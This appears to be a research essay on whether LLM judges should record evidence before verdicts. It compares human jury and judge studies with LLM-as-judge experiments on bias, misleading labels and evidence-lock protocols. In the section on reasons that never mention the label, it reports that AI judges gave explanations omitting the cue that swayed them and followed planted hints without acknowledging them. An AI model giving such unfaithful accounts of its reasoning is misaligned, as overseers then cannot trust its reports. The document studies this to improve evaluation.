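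Trial structure is on the same list of consistent influences. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens had mock juries hear a simulated lawsuit over toxic pollution. Juries that considered the cause of the harm separately were less likely to find for the plaintiffs than juries that heard the whole case together. Separating the question may have kept sympathy for the injured from influencing the decision about cause, or it may have deprived jurors of context they needed. The result fits either explanation, and because the simulated case had no known right answer, the verdicts can't show which procedure was more accurate.

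### Juries that vote first

Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington's 1983 book *Inside the Jury* distinguishes two ways a jury can deliberate once it has heard all the evidence. An evidence-driven jury works through the evidence and tries to agree on what happened before it votes. A verdict-driven jury votes early, and its members then argue for the sides they have taken. Whether to ask an AI judge for its evidence or its verdict first is a similar choice, since the judge, like the jury, sees the same material either way.

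*The Journey vs. the Destination*, a guide for trial lawyers from the law firm Proskauer, favours the first style. It warns that early votes tend to split jurors into opposing groups, which may hinder open debate. Discussing the evidence first, it says, may help jurors in a minority find others who share their doubts.

It is less clear that the style changes verdicts. For their 1966 book *The American Jury*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 real trials and reconstructed the juries' first ballots. Devine and colleagues report that in these trials the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. Jurors may have become attached to their first vote or given in to the majority, or the evidence may have been strong enough to persuade most jurors before the ballot and the rest afterwards. The figure also doesn't show that discussion is useless,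 because in an evidence-driven jury much of the discussion comes before the first ballot and may have produced the majority.

Another weakness in comparing the two styles is that Hastie and colleagues observed how their mock juries deliberated and did not assign them a style. A jury whose members already agree has little reason to postpone the vote, so verdict-driven juries may have had easier discussions from the start. Randomly assigning juries to vote first or discuss the evidence first would remove this problem.

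Discussing evidence early can also do harm. In 1995 the Arizona Supreme Court began to let jurors discuss the evidence before a trial ended. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* reports that a 2018 article by Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung found that this kind of discussion can systematically bias verdicts. One plausible reason is that the plaintiff presents first, so jurors who talk halfway through have heard more from the plaintiff. An AI judge that records observations after reading only part of a log could become biased in the same way.

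### Facts that drift towards the verdict

According to the most widely adopted account of how jurors decide, which Devine and colleagues call the story model, jurors try to assemble the evidence into a coherent whole that fits what they already know about the world. The legal scholar Dan Simon, working with the psychologist Keith Holyoak and others, studied how this affects the way people judge each piece of evidence.

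In their experiments, people first rated a series of ambiguous points on their own, such as whether an online message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. They then read a legal dispute in which some of the points favoured one side and some the other, chose a winner, and rated the points again. The points had no logical connection to each other, and the first ratings showed little pattern. The later ratings had shifted so that almost every point seemed to support the chosen winner. Simon calls this a coherence shift, and the group found that it began before people had committed to a decision.

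This is a problem for any procedure that relies on writing the findings first. The earlier diagram has an arrow from the record to the verdict, but here an emerging verdict also changes the record. A judge leaning towards the pianist may sincerely find a doubtful witness convincing, and will write that down before announcing a decision. The ratings people made before they knew about the dispute did not shift, which supports recording observations before the observer learns what depends on them.

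It can be reasonable to reinterpret one piece of evidence in light of another. If a traffic camera shows the car at 45 miles an hour, a hesitant witness who said the driver was speeding becomes more credible. The mistake is to trust the witness more because you favour a verdict, then count the testimony as independent support for that verdict. Simon's materials were also deliberately ambiguous, and there would be less room for interpretations to drift with a clear photograph of a speedometer.

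### Judges who wrote their reasons first

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) tested whether writing reasons before a decision makes serving Chinese judges less susceptible to a biasing cue. The main experiment took place at a judges' college in Zhejiang province, where 145 judges were attending short courses. An earlier account of it appears in a doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016).

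The judges read about a case in which three men robbed a woman of a handbag containing 80,360 yuan. She chased their motorcycle in her car and knocked them down, and one died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or a crime, and give a sentence. Half also read that she was a government official, that the money was a bribe, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribery. The bribe should not have affected the decision.

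Some judges decided at once, some wrote down reasons first, and some had to wait one minute first. The table gives the average sentence in years.

| Procedure | Judges told of the bribe | Judges not told |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 | 0.74 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The bribe added about 1.3 years when judges decided at once and about a third of a year when they wrote reasons first. Only the first gap is statistically significant, but showing that the procedure worked requires testing whether the two gaps differ. Liu estimates that writing reasons shrank the gap by 0.96 years, with a standard error of 0.53, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of two years to a very slight increase. The result is promising but needs a larger sample.

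Waiting a minute did about as well as writing reasons, at least in sentencing. Liu infers that writing helps by making judges deliberate, although the conviction rates complicate this. Compared with judges who didn't know of the bribe, those who did convicted 15 percentage points more often when they decided at once, 14 points more often after the wait, and slightly less often after writing reasons. None of these differences is statistically significant. If the benefit comes from extra thinking time, the result doesn't translate directly to AI, because a language model does no thinking during a pause. It would have to produce more text, which could itself be biased.

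The writing task also differed from an ordinary judicial opinion, which defends one result. Judges had to give reasons that might justify each of the two verdicts, with the case and the bribe still on the screen. Some or all of the benefit may therefore have come from making judges consider both sides, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of writing first.

A second case tested whether the procedures made judges disregard information in general. Half the judges learned that the defendant, a thief, had a recent conviction, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The conviction added between 0.85 and 1.05 years under all three procedures, so judges who wrote reasons still used relevant information. An AI judge would ideally show the same pattern, with fewer harmful flips and no loss of helpful ones. But in the theft case judges wrote only about why their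 intended sentence was appropriate, so the writing task differed from the one in the first case.

In another experiment in the dissertation, all the judges wrote reasons, and the only difference was whether they wrote them before or after giving a verdict. A poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had injured a pedestrian, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Full compensation was ordered by 24 of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave their verdict first. The judges who wrote their reasons first were also less confident in their decisions (56% compared with 69%). Liu suggests that the judges who had already decided used their reasons to convince themselves.

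The difference in verdicts is large, but it doesn't clearly show a reduction in bias. No group read a version without the sympathetic details, so it is unclear whether writing first reduced the effect of sympathy or made judges stricter in general. Liu treats full compensation as the legally correct answer but also describes the cases as close. The judges had also signed up for an academic writing course, so they may have been unusually good at learning from what they wrote.

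How people handle conflicts between law and sympathy may also be a poor guide to how AI judges will. Experiments described by Bar-Ilan University compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions. Unlike the people, the models did not balance the law against fairness in the particular case.

### Findings written to fit the result

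A judge who has chosen a result improperly can still write a respectable opinion. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found in experiments that Chinese judges may use various legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by improper factors. Opinions can also leave out proper influences. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, but Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that earlier decisions still seemed to affect their rulings significantly. The judges spent more time reading earlier decisions than statutes, yet rarely mentioned those decisions in their reasons.

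Liu found that delegating the writing of reasons, as some judges do to law clerks, reinforced bias. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where the judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. The judge therefore loses whatever discipline comes from having to write the reasons before deciding.

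Defenders of written findings can reply that another court can check the findings whatever the judge's motives were. If the judge finds that the driver was going 45 miles an hour when every witness and instrument put the speed at 30, an appeal court can overturn the finding without asking whether the judge felt sorry for the pianist. Similarly, an AI judge's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a developer can still check its factual claims against the log.

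Appeal courts, however, give trial judges considerable latitude. Washington State Bar Association's *Comparison With Federal Rule* quotes the federal standard, under which a finding stands unless it is "clearly erroneous". The appeal court must also respect the trial judge's opportunity to assess the witnesses. If one credible witness says 45 and another says 30, the judge can believe the first out of sympathy and the finding will probably survive. Review is therefore better at catching findings that the evidence rules out than at catching errors in ambiguous cases, where coherence shifts have most of their effect.

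Review can also discourage full explanations. According to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment*, some Chinese judges write as little as possible because a longer judgment makes it easier for the parties and the appeal court to find mistakes. A developer who penalised an AI judge for each false entry in its evidence record could create the same incentive, unless omissions also counted as errors. Finding omissions requires the source material, so the developer has to keep it for the reviewer even if the final judge never sees it.

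### Simulated jurors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 language models as jurors on a benchmark called JuryBench. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed, and profiles of 12 jurors ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each model played each juror and chose a charge or an acquittal, both with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant. The study collected 432,000 decisions.

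Depending on the model, the statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of comparisons. When it changed the verdict, it often made it harsher, and the average verdict became harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with research on people who make up their minds early in a trial, and concludes that the models have "sticky early impressions".

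The experiment doesn't establish this. The prompt gave each simulated juror the case and any statement together, and the verdicts with and without the statement appear to come from separate runs, so a juror who read the statement would have had no earlier impression to keep. The verdict may have stayed the same because the evidence did, and a defendant's plea added little to it. Testing for persistence would require one group of simulated jurors to record a verdict before reading the statement and another to read everything at once. If early impressions persist, the statement should change the first group's verdicts less.

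Wu also asked 12 people to judge 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement, and about 70% of their verdicts did not change. These people did have an earlier verdict to defend, but no comparison group read everything at once, so the figure for people is ambiguous in the same way.

The models were also more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds suited the politics of the juror they were playing. This is weak evidence of bias in the models themselves, because the prompt gave each one a political character and told it that this background might affect its decision. The leniency appeared even though the prompt asked for a justification of around 50 words before the verdict. A second pass then regenerated any verdict that did not fit its justification, much as a judge sends back a jury whose answers contradict its verdict. Wu never reversed the order, so we can't tell from the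 results whether writing the justification first made the verdicts better or worse.

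## Asking for the evidence before the score in one answer

The easiest way to separate observation from verdict is to ask for the evidence before the verdict in a single answer. The judge of the database migration would write "200 rows expected, 200 present, one timeout warning" and then "finished", instead of giving its verdict first and explaining it afterwards. The developer changes a line or two of the prompt and doesn't need a second call. But the reviewer's note is still in the judge's context throughout, so any protection has to come from writing the evidence first.

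### Raters who recalled behaviour first

Psychologists who study job appraisals have tried the same thing with human raters. In structured free recall, the rater lists specific things a person did, both good and bad, before rating them. Bauer and Baltes (2002), in *Reducing the Effects of Gender Stereotypes on Performance Evaluations*, gave 247 college students written descriptions of how male or female professors had performed. Students with traditional views of gender rated the women less accurately and more harshly, and structured recall eliminated both effects. Baltes, Bauer and Frensch (2007), in *Does a structured free recall intervention reduce the effect of stereotypes*, found that it also led raters with a negative stereotype of Black managers to penalize Black men less.

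The structure may be essential. An earlier experiment, *Removing performance cue effects in evaluative ratings* (Baltes, 1996), gave raters a positive or negative cue about a performance before they observed it, much like the reviewer's note. Some raters then recalled what they had seen, with no instruction to cover both sides. They recalled more good behaviour after a positive cue and more bad behaviour after a negative one. This unstructured recall did not reduce the bias in their ratings. The bias in what they recalled also did not explain the bias in their ratings, which suggests that the cue affected the ratings directly as well as distorting recall.

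Later studies of the structured version are less encouraging. Sirabian (2017), in *Efficacy Of A Structured Free Recall Intervention To Improve Rating Quality*, randomly assigned 408 people to structured recall, a standard form of rater training, or no training. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in halo error, the tendency to let a general impression colour ratings of separate qualities. Halo error is a different problem from stereotyping, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, but it limits how far they generalise. *The effectiveness of three strategies to reduce the influence of bias* reports that structured recall and two other techniques worked less well for raters with more implicit bias against female leaders.

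The human results may also depend on memory. Baltes and colleagues' second study suggests that structured recall works by changing how strong a memory must be before a rater retrieves it. An LLM judge has the whole log in its prompt when it gives its verdict, so it doesn't have to recall the evidence from memory.

### What the order can change

Three papers from 2023 applied this idea to LLM judges. Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, found that judges' preferences changed when two answers swapped places. As part of their remedy, they had the judge write its evidence before its scores, repeated this several times, and averaged the scores. *G-Eval* had the model list evaluation steps based on the marking criteria and then fill in a score. Those steps are a plan for judging and contain no observations about the text. Chiang and Lee, in *A Closer Look into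 Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared asking for a rating and then an explanation with asking for an analysis and then a rating. Both brought ChatGPT's ratings closer to people's than asking for a number alone.

The argument for putting evidence first is that a language model generates text from left to right, with each word depending on the words before it. In the earlier notation, X is the source material, Z the note, E the evidence record and V the verdict. A judge that writes its evidence first produces a given verdict with probability

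P(V | X, Z) = Σ_E P(E | X, Z) · P(V | X, Z, E)

where the sum runs over every record the judge might write. A judge that writes its verdict first has no E to draw on at that point. It can't count the rows on the page and then use the count. The prompt already contains the request for reasons, however, so the verdict can depend on the request even though it can't depend on the reasons. That might be why explaining afterwards also helped in Chiang and Lee's test.

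The formula doesn't guarantee that evidence first is better, because the judge also bases its verdict on any mistakes in the evidence it wrote. Suppose a judge that gives its verdict first is right 85% of the time. If it writes its evidence first, it is right 95% of the time when that evidence is accurate and 30% of the time when it contains an error. If the evidence is accurate in 80% of cases, the judge gives the right verdict in 82% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30), which is below the original 85%. It needs accurate evidence in about 85% of cases to break even.

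### Swapping the two fields

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, directly tested the order of critique and verdict. Their judges read an answer to a medical or scientific question and decided whether it met a single criterion, such as mentioning a particular side effect. In one version the judge wrote a short critique and then gave a true-or-false verdict, in another it gave the verdict first, and in a third it gave only the verdict.

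The researchers then used the verdicts as rewards to train small language models, and a stronger model graded the results. Training worked best with the verdict before the critique in 12 of 16 settings, counting ties. The advantage came mainly from the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, with which verdict first beat critique first in all eight settings. With the larger GPT-OSS-20B, verdict first won four settings, lost two and tied two, mostly by small margins. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then anchor its verdict on it, as in the example above.

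In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B, a judge of intermediate size, verdict first won three of four comparisons. That count overstates the support for verdict first, because the wins were by 0.001 to 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the loss was by 0.035.

Training results measure judging only indirectly, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate of the three versions in five of eight settings. Compared with critique first, it recognised more criteria that an answer had met but missed more failures. A developer checking whether agents finished their tasks might avoid verdict first, since it would pass more failed runs.

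In seven of eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote the critique second. Zhang and colleagues count this as a reason to put the verdict first. But a judge that has already committed to "true" can write a reason for "true", so the match may be a sign of rationalisation. If a judge writes its critique first and then contradicts it, the developer can at least look for the contradiction.

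None of these prompts contained a misleading note or score. We can therefore learn a good deal from the experiment about whether asking for evidence first makes small judges more accurate, but little about whether it makes any judge harder to sway.

### Reasoning first in a comparison of nine strategies

Larger judges did better when they reasoned first. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges, all from 2025 or earlier and since surpassed by newer models. One method required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Another asked for a verdict and scores from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. The baseline prompt also asked for reasoning but didn't require a step-by-step analysis first, so the comparison isolates the effect of order less cleanly than Zhang and colleagues' does.

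The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels on 400 answer pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar. In the LLMBar pairs, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench: baseline | MT-Bench: criterion scores | MT-Bench: reasoning first | LLMBar: baseline | LLMBar: criterion scores | LLMBar: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
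| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 |

Asking for reasoning before the score never lowered agreement, but only Claude's gains are statistically significant. Soumik made 20 comparisons, and after correcting for that number, Claude's gain on MT-Bench remains significant under one statistical test but not another. Asking for criterion scores first did less well, and it lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by eight points. A score for clarity is already a small verdict, so a judge that writes five such scores has not separated observation from judgement. It may anchor on those scores, as Tversky and Kahneman's students anchored on the results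 of their first few multiplications.

Claude's gain may come more from calling fewer ties than from observing better. It called 98 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie with the baseline prompt, but only 14 when it reasoned first. Human labellers called 97 ties, so when Claude reasoned first it must have disagreed with them on at least 83 of those pairs, and its improvement came from the pairs where they had a preference. LLMBar has no equal pairs, so a judge that stops calling ties has an advantage there too.

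Soumik also measured two biases on pairs of answers with equivalent content. The first is a preference for headings and bullet points over plain prose, scored as the share of pairs on which the judge chose the formatted answer minus the share on which it chose the plain one. Reasoning first lowered this score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second is a preference for longer answers whose extra length is mostly filler, scored in a similar way. GPT-4o went from almost neutral (-0.04) to 0.26, and every other judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved towards the longer answer. With only 50 pairs, the smaller shifts could be noise. Reasoning first may favour longer answers because a judge listing the merits of each answer finds more to list in the longer one.

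The largest gains on MT-Bench came from a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with criterion scores, run twice with the answers in opposite positions. This method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Because it changes several things at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of putting the reasoning first.

### Models that reason before they answer

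Many newer models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the order of fields in the answer may matter much less. A judge could query the database, weigh the note and settle on "failed" during its reasoning, then fill in an evidence field followed by a verdict field. The evidence would appear first, but the judge would have written it after deciding. A judge told to put its verdict first may also have already examined the evidence in detail. The order of the fields therefore doesn't show when the judge examined the evidence or reached its verdict.

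Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this account, since it reasons before answering by default and gained almost nothing from a prompt requiring it to. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also reasons by default, and it gained two to three points. Those gains are small enough to be due to chance, so the two models don't show whether the account is right. A developer could test it by running one model with reasoning on and off, and swapping the order of the evidence and score fields in each setting.

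### Reasons that never mention the label

A developer might still want the written evidence as a check on what influenced the judge. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether it can serve that purpose. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers to a Reddit question, or the better of two short stories, and to give a brief reason. They labelled each text with a sentence saying, for example, that an expert or a language model had written it, or that it dated from 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

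The date had the largest effect. GPT-4o chose the first of two Reddit answers 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% of the time with the dates reversed. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. Gemini also chose the first of two stories 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a person and the other to a language model, and 61% of the time with the labels swapped. Some of the smaller effects, of three or four points on 100 pairs, may be due to chance.

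The researchers ran 34 combinations of model, text and label, with 100 judgements in each, and none of the written reasons mentioned the label. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead. A date can be relevant, since an explanation from 1950 could be out of date, but a judge that relied on the date for that reason should have mentioned it.

The prompt listed the choice before the reason, so every explanation came after the choice. The experiment shows that such explanations can't reveal what swayed a judge, but it doesn't show whether writing the reasons first would have weakened the labels' effect. Reasons written first would probably still have left out the labels' influence. Marioriyad and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reasoning models often followed a hint planted in a question and rarely acknowledged it, even though they reasoned before answering.

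Bias in a model's reasoning is also an imperfect guide to bias in its answer. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on questions designed to expose stereotypes, such as who committed a crime when the text doesn't say. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6. The true correlation could be higher, because the study had to rely on imperfect automated methods to detect biased reasoning, and measurement errors lower the measured correlation.

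Even so, the reasoning influenced the answers. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers, and biased reasoning had the opposite effect. Asking the models to produce their own reasoning reduced bias in some and increased it in others, so asking a model to write a record doesn't ensure that the record will be unbiased.

### Proof before preference

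*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) introduces a stricter evidence-first protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, and tests it against misleading labels. A judge comparing two summaries of a document first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports every note with a quotation. It then uses only those notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, adds up the scores and names a winner or a tie.

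The notes that Tapwal and colleagues call "locked" are locked only by an instruction. Their printed prompt is a single template containing the document, both summaries and their labels, so the judge can see the labels both when it writes the notes and when it decides. The printed output format has fields only for the verdict and a justification, so it is unclear how the judge recorded its notes. By contrast, Singh's evidence lock withholds the source from the final call, and he compares it with a structured one-call prompt.

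In the main test, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little reason to prefer either. But the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older, traditional method. The table shows how one of the five judges, Gemma-2-9B, decided 1,000 pairs. Each cell gives the number of verdicts for summary 1, summary 2 and a tie.

| Prompt | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as the language model's | Labels swapped |
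|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then explanation | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 |
| Judge by named criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 |

Labels changed the verdicts greatly with the first two prompts but almost not at all under Proof-Before-Preference. The other four judges, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. Without labels, the five judges called a tie in 82% to 94% of cases under Proof-Before-Preference. That was usually the right answer, since two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

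However, a judge that answered "tie" to everything would look just as resistant. To show that the protocol improves judgement, the test would also need pairs in which one summary is clearly better and the label sometimes favours the worse one. A good judge would still choose the better summary. The same objection applies to another of the paper's results. When the researchers revealed the true labels after a first verdict, the judges changed their minds in 76% to 85% of cases with the ordinary prompt and in 5% to 22% under the protocol. Changing the labels doesn't make two near-identical summaries any less alike, so a judge that has called a tie has little reason to revise it.

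How the labels affected the judges under the other prompts is also unclear. A judge that trusted the labels should have switched to summary 2 when they were swapped, but Gemma still preferred summary 1, and two other judges chose it all 1,000 times with the ordinary prompt. Tapwal and colleagues describe this in one place as following the misleading labels and in another as moving against them. The presence of labels may have disturbed the judges' choices more than the labels' content did. The paper reports no confidence intervals, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

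In this experiment a developer could have deleted the labels, so the protocol would be more useful against cues that are part of the text. Tapwal and colleagues tested two such cues by padding one summary with redundant sentences or rewriting it in a more confident tone. Each change moved up to 11% of verdicts towards the altered summary with the ordinary prompt, up to 14% when the judge worked from named criteria, and no more than 2% under Proof-Before-Preference. A good judge should go further with padding and mark the summary down, because redundant sentences make it worse.

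## When the final judge sees only the evidence record

A judge told to use only the notes can still reread the source if it is in the prompt. The evidence lock that Singh tested in August 2026 prevents this by removing the source from the final call. Singh found that the lock made verdicts worse, while asking for evidence in a single call changed almost nothing.

### Four ways to judge a pair

In each of Singh's four protocols, a judge compares two answers to the same task and chooses A, B or a tie.

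| Protocol | Calls | Visible while gathering evidence | Visible when deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | Task and both answers | The same |
| Structured one-call | 1 | Task and both answers | The same, plus the evidence just written |
| Evidence lock | 2 | Task and both answers | The record only |
| Pointwise lock | 3 | Task and one answer in each of two calls | The two written assessments only |

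The standard prompt asks the judge to explain its reasoning and name the decisive criterion. The structured prompt also asks for exact evidence from both answers. In the evidence lock, the first call lists the strengths and errors of each answer but must not say which is better. Software then stores this record with a hash that would expose any later change, and passes it to the second call.

The pointwise lock builds on an older idea. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that judges were harder to fool when they scored two answers separately. On pairs where the worse answer looked good but ignored the instruction, GPT-4o-mini was right 78% of the time when scoring separately and 68% when comparing directly. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, direct comparison did better, by 67% to 62%. The paper proposes that the judge analyse each answer alone, then compare the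 two answers using both analyses. Singh's version keeps the separate analyses but doesn't show the final judge the answers.

### The comparisons and their labels

Singh drew 500 comparisons from each of three datasets. The first is *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people rate each pair of chatbot responses. They discarded pairs on which the raters strongly disagreed, so the remaining cases are clearer than average. The second, FeedbackQA, has several passages answering each question, and Singh paired the passage people rated highest with the one they rated lowest.

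The third dataset is OpenAI's CoVal, in which people ranked four responses to a question about values. Singh took one pair of responses per question, in which a majority preferred one to the other. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) stress in *CoVal* that the dataset doesn't describe a single correct answer. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion for a good answer was to avoid religious commentary unless asked, while another was to include relevant Islamic context.

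Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with reasoning switched on, judged all 1,500 comparisons under each protocol and in both answer orders, for a total of 24,000 judgements. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

### What the lock cost

The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human preference and the inconsistency rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The inconsistency rates for the structured and pointwise protocols come from adding Singh's reported differences to the standard rates, so they may be off by about 0.1 because of rounding.

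| Protocol | Agreement: Claude | Agreement: GPT-5 | Inconsistency: Claude | Inconsistency: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Structured one-call | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 18.6% | 12.7% |

The structured prompt is the most informative baseline for the evidence lock because both call for explicit evidence. Compared with it, the lock lowered agreement by 4.3 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). It raised inconsistency by 9.5 points for Claude (7.4 to 11.7) and 8.0 points for GPT-5 (5.8 to 10.2).

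Singh compares the pointwise lock only with standard judging. The pointwise lock lowered agreement by 8.0 points for Claude and 6.5 for GPT-5, and raised inconsistency by 7.7 points (5.4 to 10.0) and 4.4 points (2.5 to 6.4), respectively. The breakdown by dataset also uses standard judging as the baseline. The evidence lock lowered agreement in all six combinations of judge and dataset, by between 2.4 points (Claude on HelpSteer3) and 7.2 points (GPT-5 on CoVal), so the result doesn't depend on one kind of question.

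The structured prompt itself made no clear difference. Compared with standard judging, it raised agreement by 0.7 points for Claude and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5, and both intervals include zero. But in Soumik's experiment, an older Claude model gained seven points or more from reasoning first. Singh's judges reasoned before writing anything visible, and even the standard prompt asked for an explanation, so a structured record had less to add.

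Locking led to worse verdicts than the structured prompt and also used more than twice as many tokens (short pieces of text). Claude wrote an average of 1,279 tokens per judgement under the standard protocol, 1,864 with the structured prompt, 4,183 under the evidence lock and 6,825 under the pointwise lock.

### How a distinction disappears

Suppose a traveller asks which bus will reach the station before a 9:10 train on Saturday, and pastes in the timetable. Answer A recommends the number 14, due at 8:55, and gives directions to the stop. Answer B recommends the number 22, due at 9:02, and gives no directions. According to a footnote in the timetable, the 14 runs only on weekdays, so anyone who follows answer A will miss the train.

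The first call misses the footnote and the day. It records that A's bus is due 15 minutes before the train and comes with directions, while B's is due 8 minutes before and has no directions. Based on this record, the final call sensibly chooses A.

Suppose a second traveller asks the same question about a Monday. The answers and the record are the same as before, but this time A really is better. Because the final call receives identical text in both cases, even a perfect model has no basis for choosing B for the first traveller and A for the second. The data processing inequality sets this limit. A final judge that could see the timetable might also miss the footnote, but there would be a second chance to notice it.

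A record can also list every relevant fact and still omit how much each one matters. The first call isn't allowed to name a winner, and a sentence like "A's mistake is far more serious than B's missing directions" comes close to doing so. Singh suggests that the records left out distinctions, compressed trade-offs or kept a framing that depended on the order of the answers.

An exploratory analysis of Claude's explanations fits this account. A separate model compared them with the reasons people had given for their preferences. Under standard judging, Claude mentioned the criterion that people found decisive in 73.4% of cases, compared with 72.1% with the structured prompt, 65.2% under the evidence lock and 62.1% under the pointwise lock. The evidence lock's rate was 8.2 points lower than the standard baseline (6.4 to 10.0). Unsupported claims stayed at about 2%, which suggests that missing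 evidence was a bigger problem in the records than invented evidence.

But differences between the prompts may account for part of that fall. The standard and structured prompts require the judge to name the decisive criterion, whereas the lock requires only the criteria that apply. The share of verdicts that were right for the wrong reason rose from 2.6% under standard judging to 4.3% under the lock, but it was 3.8% with the structured prompt, so the lock can't explain most of that increase.

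### Noise or order bias?

The rise in inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean the lock made judges more biased towards one position. Singh ran each order only once, and neither model could reason at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if the answers had stayed in place.

A small amount of randomness could produce the whole effect. Suppose a judge has no position bias, gives its usual verdict on each pair 95% of the time, and otherwise gives one particular alternative. Two runs will disagree on 9.5% of pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), almost exactly Claude's inconsistency with the structured prompt. If the 95% falls to 90%, they will disagree on 18% of pairs, close to Claude's 18.9% under the lock. A lock could easily add this randomness, because both the evidence record and the verdict vary from run to run.

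Real judges vary in their verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 closely matched pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one for that pair. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, so this figure may also include some position bias. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, separated randomness from position bias by also repeating prompts without swapping the answers. They concluded that randomness did not explain the position bias of capable judges. The same check would show how much of Singh's increase comes from position bias. The increase is a drawback for a developer who needs a dependable verdict, whatever its cause.

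### The benefit Singh did not test

The main reason to use an evidence lock is to keep misleading notes from the final judge. Singh planted no false opinion or earlier score, so the experiment could detect only bias from answer order. A lock is poorly suited to removing that bias because the record still presents A and B in an order. Strong judges may also have little of this bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The difference was only 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

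Singh therefore measured the loss from a lock but not its main benefit. If a lock caused the same loss of four to six points elsewhere, it would be worthwhile only where a note's direct effect on the verdict lost the judge more points than that. The loss could be smaller for factual questions, because it is easier to record completely whether all 200 rows reached a database than why one answer to a question about values is better than another.

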